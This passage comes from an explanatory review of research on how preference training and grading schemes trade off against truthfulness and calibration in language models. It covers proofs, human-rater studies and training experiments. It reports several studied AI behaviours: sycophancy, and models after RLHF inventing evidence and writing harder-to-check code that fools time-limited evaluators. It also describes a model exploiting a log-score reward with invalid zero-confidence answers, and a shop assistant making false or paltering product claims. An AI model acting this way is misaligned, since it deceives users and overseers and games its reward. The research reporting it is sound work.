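The same algebra gives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is wrong. The smallest sufficient penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and its average over corrections. For the two answers with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2, which makes their rewards equal and keeps the true answer at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. They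 have not tested the penalty in training, and it needs a detector that reliably recognizes agreement. It also overrides the learned preference, so if raters really do prefer the false answer, developers who use it are choosing truth over preference.

### When steps towards accuracy and calibration oppose each other

The identity also helps explain a result about correctness training. Suppose a model samples responses to one prompt, and each response y contains an answer and a stated confidence φ(y). Let R(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The average of R is the model's accuracy on the prompt, and the average of φ is its overall confidence.

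Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that the direction that raises accuracy opposes the direction that improves calibration, under two assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so the average of φ exceeds the average of R.
- Confidence covaries positively with correctness, so the more confident responses are more often right.

They compare the two directions in the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the response probabilities. The most efficient way to lower average confidence in this metric is to make high-confidence responses rarer, which amounts to training with −φ as the reward. Accuracy then changes at a rate of −Cov(R, φ) by the covariance identity, and this rate is negative under the second assumption.

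If the model is underconfident, better calibration requires more confidence. Making confident responses more common then improves both calibration and accuracy, so the two goals do not conflict. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the calibration goal gives no reason to change its confidence, so there is again no conflict. There is also no conflict if confidence is unrelated to correctness, because the covariance between confidence and correctness is zero.

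The result depends on a less visible choice in the proof, where Ma and colleagues define calibration as the match between average confidence and accuracy but hold accuracy fixed when they differentiate it. Suppose half the responses are right and state 90% confidence, while the other half are wrong and state 70%. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%, so both assumptions hold.

| Share of right responses | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
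|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| 50% (start) | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

In the proof, a step towards the first row counts as an improvement in calibration because confidence falls towards the original accuracy of 50%. But accuracy falls faster, so the gap between them widens. A step towards the last row improves both accuracy and calibration. The same improvement is possible for any overconfident model whose responses keep their stated confidence, because moving probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by the amount moved and average confidence by at most that amount.

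The conflict occurs when an algorithm measures accuracy on a batch of samples, treats that accuracy as a constant, and lets the calibration update change the answers as well as the confidences. Even then, the equality with the covariance holds only if the model can adjust each response's probability separately. In a network with shared parameters, the sign may differ.

To address the conflict, Ma and colleagues apply the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The model can then state lower confidence without giving fewer correct answers. In their experiments, accuracy stayed close to the level reached with ordinary correctness training.

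### A reward that is best for both

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove a more favourable result for RLCR, MIT's calibration method. With R for correctness as before and c for the stated confidence, the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss:

reward = R − (c − R)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the Brier loss averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

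p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence c = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² increases with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The policy that maximizes the reward is therefore best for both correctness and calibration.

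Correctness needs enough weight for this to work. With only the Brier loss, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, earns an expected −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 at 50%, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier term alone, the model's accuracy fell to zero. If correctness has a weight of 0.5, the expected reward is p² − 0.5p, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still scores higher than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. A weight of 1 is just enough to remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

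For the log score, no finite weight is enough. With a weight of 1, an honest answer earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.25, the expected reward is 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. That wrong answer scores higher than any answer less than about 65% likely to be right. A larger weight on correctness shrinks this range but never removes it, because near p = 0 the log penalty for honest uncertainty grows faster than any fixed bonus for correctness.

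Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy prediction task, where a model trained with the log version of the reward learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The same reward didn't cause this collapse on questions about Wikipedia passages, so models don't always learn to exploit the loophole.

Under the Brier version, the reward is between 0 and 1 for a right answer and between −1 and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so correctness never covaries negatively with the reward. By the covariance identity, more optimization pressure cannot lower accuracy on a prompt, even while the model is overconfident. This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' proposition, because RLCR compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome, while Ma and colleagues compare two averages.

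Ma and colleagues use their proposition to explain why RLCR was less accurate than ordinary correctness training in their experiments. Another possible reason is that RLCR's reward can give a weaker signal to get the answer right. If a model states the same confidence c in every response, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under the plain correctness reward. On a hard problem with c = 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, a fifth as large. The best policy is unchanged, but the model may take longer to reach it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely cancel this effect, but Damani and colleagues left that division out of their own training.

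The theorem covers only stated confidence. On the shop's damaged-order messages, with their 70/30 split, the best RLCR policy always answers A and states 70% confidence. Because it answers A with probability 1, its token probabilities for the answer are as overconfident as after training for correctness alone. RLCR avoids the conflict by having the model state its uncertainty separately from its answer.

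### Why right-or-zero grading favours guesses

A chat user may prefer "I don't know" to a guess with 10% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that common grading schemes never reward abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 point and both errors and abstentions score 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is more than abstaining scores whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

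They propose a penalty for errors based on a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for t = 0.9. The last case fits the shop's refunds, where the software should act alone only above 90% confidence.

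Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 10 right.

| Scoring | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Penalty 0.25 (t = 0.2) | 60 | 62.5 |
| Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | 60 | 40 |

The guesser's extra answers are right 25% of the time, so they raise its score at a threshold of 20% but lower it at 50%. If a test doesn't state its threshold, no fixed policy is best under every penalty, unless the model is always right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated in the instructions for each question. One model can then be best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above the stated one. This requires an accurate estimate of that chance, so such a test rewards a form of calibration.

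The algebra is hard to dispute. The larger claim, that this incentive explains why hallucinations persist after post-training, depends on how strongly benchmarks influence developers. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. These grading rules make the explanation plausible, but they aren't evidence of what any developer trained for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, makes the case against accuracy-only evaluation.

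The argument applies directly to correctness training, which usually gives "I don't know" the same zero reward as an error. Adding a confidence score doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Under RLCR, a guess with probability p of being correct and an honestly stated confidence earns p² on average. This is more than the zero for abstaining, so the best policy always guesses and reports its uncertainty.

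### Why a calibrated text predictor states falsehoods

Pretraining also leads models to guess. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model that is well calibrated at predicting text must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

The proof concerns facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated predictor produces such statements about as often as they occur, but nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of its statements about these people are therefore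 false, and its error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%.

The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%.

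A more general bound in the same paper connects writing with judging. Use the model to classify texts, calling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of possible false texts. Test this classifier on an even mix of real texts and random false ones. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts a false text. Each such text has a probability above 1/E, so the share of false texts it accepts is smaller than the model's chance of writing one of them.
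- It rejects a real text. A calibrated model writes texts from below the threshold as often as they occur in real data. If V is the number of valid texts, those below the threshold can account for at most V/E of the model's probability. The rest goes to false texts.

Adding these up shows that the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, minus V/E and δ. So a model that can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will also write false ones.

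"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning in these proofs than in the rest of the debate. It requires only that texts above a single probability threshold appear about as often in the model's output as in the training data, and does not concern confidence in answers. "Fact" also has a technical meaning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework treats a statement as true only if the source of the documents can produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

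A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because post-training doesn't have to preserve the statistics of the training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it predicts web text very poorly, so δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

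Such a system gives up only calibration to the training text. A model can put the chance that a stranger was born on 7 March at 1 in 365, which is true and well calibrated but nearly useless.

### Sorting the results

| Result | Goals | Sense of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance identity | Preference and truthfulness | At the optimum or a side effect, depending on the raters |
| Gradient-conflict proposition | Correctness and calibration | Along the way, for some algorithms |
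| RLCR theorem | Correctness and calibrated stated confidence | None at the optimum |
| Right-or-zero grading | Correctness score and abstention | At the optimum |
| Kalai and Vempala's bound | Text prediction and truthfulness | At the optimum |

The RLCR theorem implies that poorly calibrated stated confidence after ordinary correctness training is a side effect, since developers can reward honest confidence without changing which answer is best. Right-or-zero grading does create a conflict over abstention, but developers can remove it by giving an error a lower score than "I don't know". The bound on text predictors applies to the goal of pretraining, which developers can abandon in post-training.

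Whether preference conflicts with truthfulness depends on why raters prefer false answers. If they prefer a false answer because it flatters them or fits their own mistake, the two goals conflict at the optimum, and changing the training algorithm won't remove the conflict. If they only dislike hedges, a true answer in plain, confident words would please them just as much, and the loss of truth is a side effect. But when the model is unsure, calibrated wording requires the hedges these raters dislike, so preference and calibration still conflict.

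## Studies of human raters: does preference track truth?

Raters may choose a false answer because they like flattery, because they dislike hedges, or because they don't realize the answer is false. In the third case they want the truth, so better checking would bring their choices closer to it. Researchers have looked for all three causes in the stored comparisons that developers train on and in experiments with people.

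### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. From these labels, a logistic regression correctly predicted the workers' choices on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. This was about as accurate as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

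No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, so these raters rewarded both agreement and truth, at least as GPT-4 judged them. The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy, since an assistant that gives a vegetarian a meatless recipe also matches the user's preferences.

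The team also had people choose between agreement and truth. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception. Five crowdworkers then compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why, under instructions not to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

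The test was demanding because the researchers produced each agreeing answer by telling a model to deceive people, sampling 4,096 attempts and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest. The workers did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so their mistakes probably came more from missing the flaws in a persuasive argument than from liking flattery. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

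The preference model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of all misconceptions. But a bare denial is also less informative, so that figure doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

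### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects which errors raters notice. Language models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, sometimes with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked each response for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported these shares of responses with factual errors:

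| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the authoritative ones, the reverse of the actual order. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

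The subset covered five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 responses. The differences between their three figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be sampling error. This gap supports part of Almeida's argument, that confident errors are hard to detect.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't establish that assertive wording raises ratings. In a separate experiment on 900 responses, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. But that analysis used only the errors crowdworkers had marked, so if they missed most errors, it understates how much raters care about the ones they notice.

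Readers also struggle to judge correctness when that is their only task. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guesswork. The readers scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token-probability confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78.

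In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only readers' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had useful information about their own reliability, but their usual explanations did not convey it. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, so readers may do better on easier everyday questions.

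### Do raters dislike hedges?

Accurate hedges help people decide when to rely on an AI. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran a trivia game about capital cities in which players could rely on an AI's answer or look up the answer later. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time, a figure that excludes the worst-scoring fifth of participants.

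When the AI made five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, players made the right decision only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though its wording was accurate by then. After five needlessly hedged right answers, players recovered to 98%. In a version without feedback, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements such as "I'm certain". A model that drops its hedges therefore sounds certain to readers even if it never claims to be.

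Raters nonetheless seem to penalise hedges slightly. In the public preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts. They also chose about 48% of the texts with explicit expressions of certainty, so they slightly favoured plain statements over both. Their bias against hedges was much weaker than the imaginary rater's, who picked confident wording over hedged wording three times in four.

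Even the small real bias against hedged answers may be partly sensible. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. A rater who can't check the facts would do well to choose the confident answer. To tell whether raters dislike hedges or are making this inference, researchers would have to vary the wording while keeping the answer the same, which previously collected comparisons don't do.

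A reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more heavily. It scored the opening words of a reply about a capital city, giving plain wording an average of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that plain wording should win 99.7% of comparisons. But the openings contained no answer and hardly resembled the training texts, so these scores may exaggerate how heavily the reward model penalizes hedges in complete replies.

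### Flattery and trust

People may want agreement for its own sake when the conversation is about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a conflict from their own lives.

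In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality on average and trusted the sycophantic model more. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones. The quality difference was the same in both experiments, which doesn't support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, although the experiments differed in other ways.

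Many people still choose a sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to report that it gave the most useful advice. This looks like a real preference for agreement, which better fact-checking would not remove.

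*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured accuracy and approval for GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the uninstructed model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the uninstructed model, which was already agreeable. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

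However, the policy questions had no right answers, so these people weren't choosing falsehoods over truths. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement. If tone caused the lower approval, training the model to disagree more warmly could restore approval without making it less accurate.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticized research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. These experiments begin to do that, but only for short conversations.

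### Do expertise, time and tools help?

If raters choose false answers because they miss the errors, knowledge, time and search tools should help. The evidence suggests that these can help, but that allowing raters to check answers is not enough on its own.

The Anthropic comparisons that Sharma and colleagues later analysed come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked the addresses with a single click. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This agreement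 rate doesn't show whose choices were closer to the truth.

Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. In responses written without special instructions, the workers still reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. Workers earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. The researchers were more careful and perhaps more expert, and the comparison doesn't show whether care or expertise mattered.

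Raters choose the accurate answer more often when the answers don't differ in style. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test with pairs of long answers similar in style and quality, where one answer in each pair contained one to three planted errors. Annotators chose the accurate answer in about 63% of comparisons, chose the inaccurate one in about 19%, and called 18% ties. Excluding ties, they chose the accurate answer 76.83% of the time.

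*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, found that an AI assistant made raters more accurate at checking facts. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Choosing between the AI's rating and the human's according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

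These methods address errors that raters would mark down if they noticed them. They are less likely to help with flattery, because raters can't use a search engine to find out who was at fault in a quarrel. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, controlling for personality and attitudes towards AI also barely changed the effect of flattery on people's judgements of their own conduct.

### Calibrated about choices, not truth

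Preference models learn what raters choose, including their mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on comparisons held back from training. They grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and counted how often raters had picked the higher-scoring answer. For models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, these rates closely matched the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions. Models also trained on comparisons of harmfulness were slightly underconfident.

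A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often workers pick each answer, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose workers choose a well-written false answer over a clumsy true one in 70 of 100 similar comparisons. A calibrated model gives the false answer a 70% chance of being chosen, and lowering that probability because the answer is false would make the model less calibrated.

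In practice, the two standards often agree. The preference model of Bai and colleagues picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But in all three cases where it was confidently wrong, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that honestly admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer explained US presidential elections but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. That example may have been unusually hard for the model, because Anthropic's researchers had written the polished answer and the model had trained only on text by language models.

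### From raters' choices to trained models

Rater studies can't establish that a model trained on raters' choices will exploit the raters' errors. Raters reward truth as well as agreement, and by the covariance identity, the effect of training also depends on the answers the model writes and how strongly it is trained.

Raters' comparisons can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one, including those trained so far only to imitate example answers. To find out how much comparisons add, researchers have to train models on them and measure sycophancy before and after.

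## Training experiments: preference and truthfulness

Comparisons of models before and after preference training have given opposite results for truthfulness. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as the GPT-3 model it started from, while one later model made false claims several times as often after training as before. Raters could check more in some experiments than in others, which seems to explain part of the difference.

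### InstructGPT's record

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs. They then trained GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on the examples and RLHF on the rankings.

The InstructGPT paper measured truthfulness in two ways. The first used tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text. Contractors found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. The second was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The paper's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though its results section calls the improvements small but significant.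 The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, it tended to withhold an answer rather than confidently state a falsehood, and it was better at this than GPT-3. These results are some evidence against Almeida's claim that preference training makes models hallucinate because reward models are more likely to penalize doubt than confident errors.

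InstructGPT even hedged too much. When the prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the output was that nobody could predict this accurately, with a list of the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this by instructing the contractors to reward epistemic humility (candour about the limits of one's knowledge). A reward model can therefore learn to favour hedges if the raters favour them, so the asymmetry Almeida describes is not built into the method.

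However, InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained first to imitate the example answers and then on preferences. In the contractors' ratings, a version trained only on the examples hallucinated even less often than InstructGPT, so imitation probably accounts for most of the improvement over GPT-3. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 therefore shows that a preference-trained model can hallucinate less than its base model, but not that preference training caused the reduction.

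Summaries are also a favourable case, because the rater can check them against the source text. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested models trained on general-purpose preference data. It covered toxicity, bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and found that the training often made the models less trustworthy.

### Raters short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that are hard to check quickly. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate arguments written by people, then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website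 where users compare replies from two models.

The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This is technically correctness training with a weak check, but the check resembled how people evaluated programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

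The researchers then asked people to judge outputs the models had produced before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question, although most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

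| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change in that column shows that the wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the first row, evaluators were less accurate than chance after training.

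After training, the reading model invented evidence, including statistics, that evaluators found more believable, and it contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

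The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Over-optimization of the reward model doesn't fully explain them either, because people's approval would not have risen if training had only exploited quirks of the reward model that people don't share.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct answers. It became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from what the reward left out, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

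### A failed replication

The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. ICLR later published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model received it. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. So in most cases the model could not learn to be right and the reward model could not check whether it was, but training could still reward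 arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the passage. But the policy and the reward model both gained access at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

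The replication also did not use human evaluators. A model can be right more often and still be more persuasive when it is wrong, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors would have fooled people.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who can't read long documents for every answer. Their paper had not mentioned either choice. Raters often lack time, but they can usually check something, and a company would normally let its model read the document it is asking about. The reading results are best treated as evidence about an extreme case, in which the reward contains almost no information about truth.

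The programming results hold up better. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

### Shoppers who see only the price

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a case where the model has the facts and the user doesn't. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G, and can see only the prices. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it lacks it, or have no information. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, they counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

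| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 6 when the claim was true, 21 when the assistant had no information and 16 when the claim was false. A reward for truth would have made the false claims less likely. The pattern fits a reward for good news, which customers can't tell from the truth before they buy.

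The team also asked the model about each product in a multiple-choice format and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They compared these beliefs with its claims to customers, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

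The index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. A model that consistently claims what it believes, or consistently claims the opposite, scores near 0. A model that makes the same claims whatever it believes scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that this happened more because the model stopped reporting the truth than because it became confused about it.

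That conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs. The probabilities may have changed less because the training rewarded conversations with shoppers, not multiple-choice answers. Even so, the information was still available in another format, which counts against the idea that preference training mainly destroys knowledge. It also suggests that developers could recover truthful answers by changing the reward.

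More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top customer satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the earlier model. But the assistant also paltered more, which means it used true statements to mislead, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. The customer loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, making paltering more harmful than unsupported claims.

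The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by 7.9% in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, and by 4.1% on political questions. A language model did the labelling and usually agreed with the majority of human judges, although the judges often disagreed among themselves about what counted as bullshit.

### Warm wording without any raters

A model might also become less truthful because raters reward a friendly style and the style affects the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of style on content in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature after a 2025 preprint. They used neither raters nor a reward model.

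The team took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. Compared with the original models, the warm ones made more errors on every set of questions:

| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
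| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
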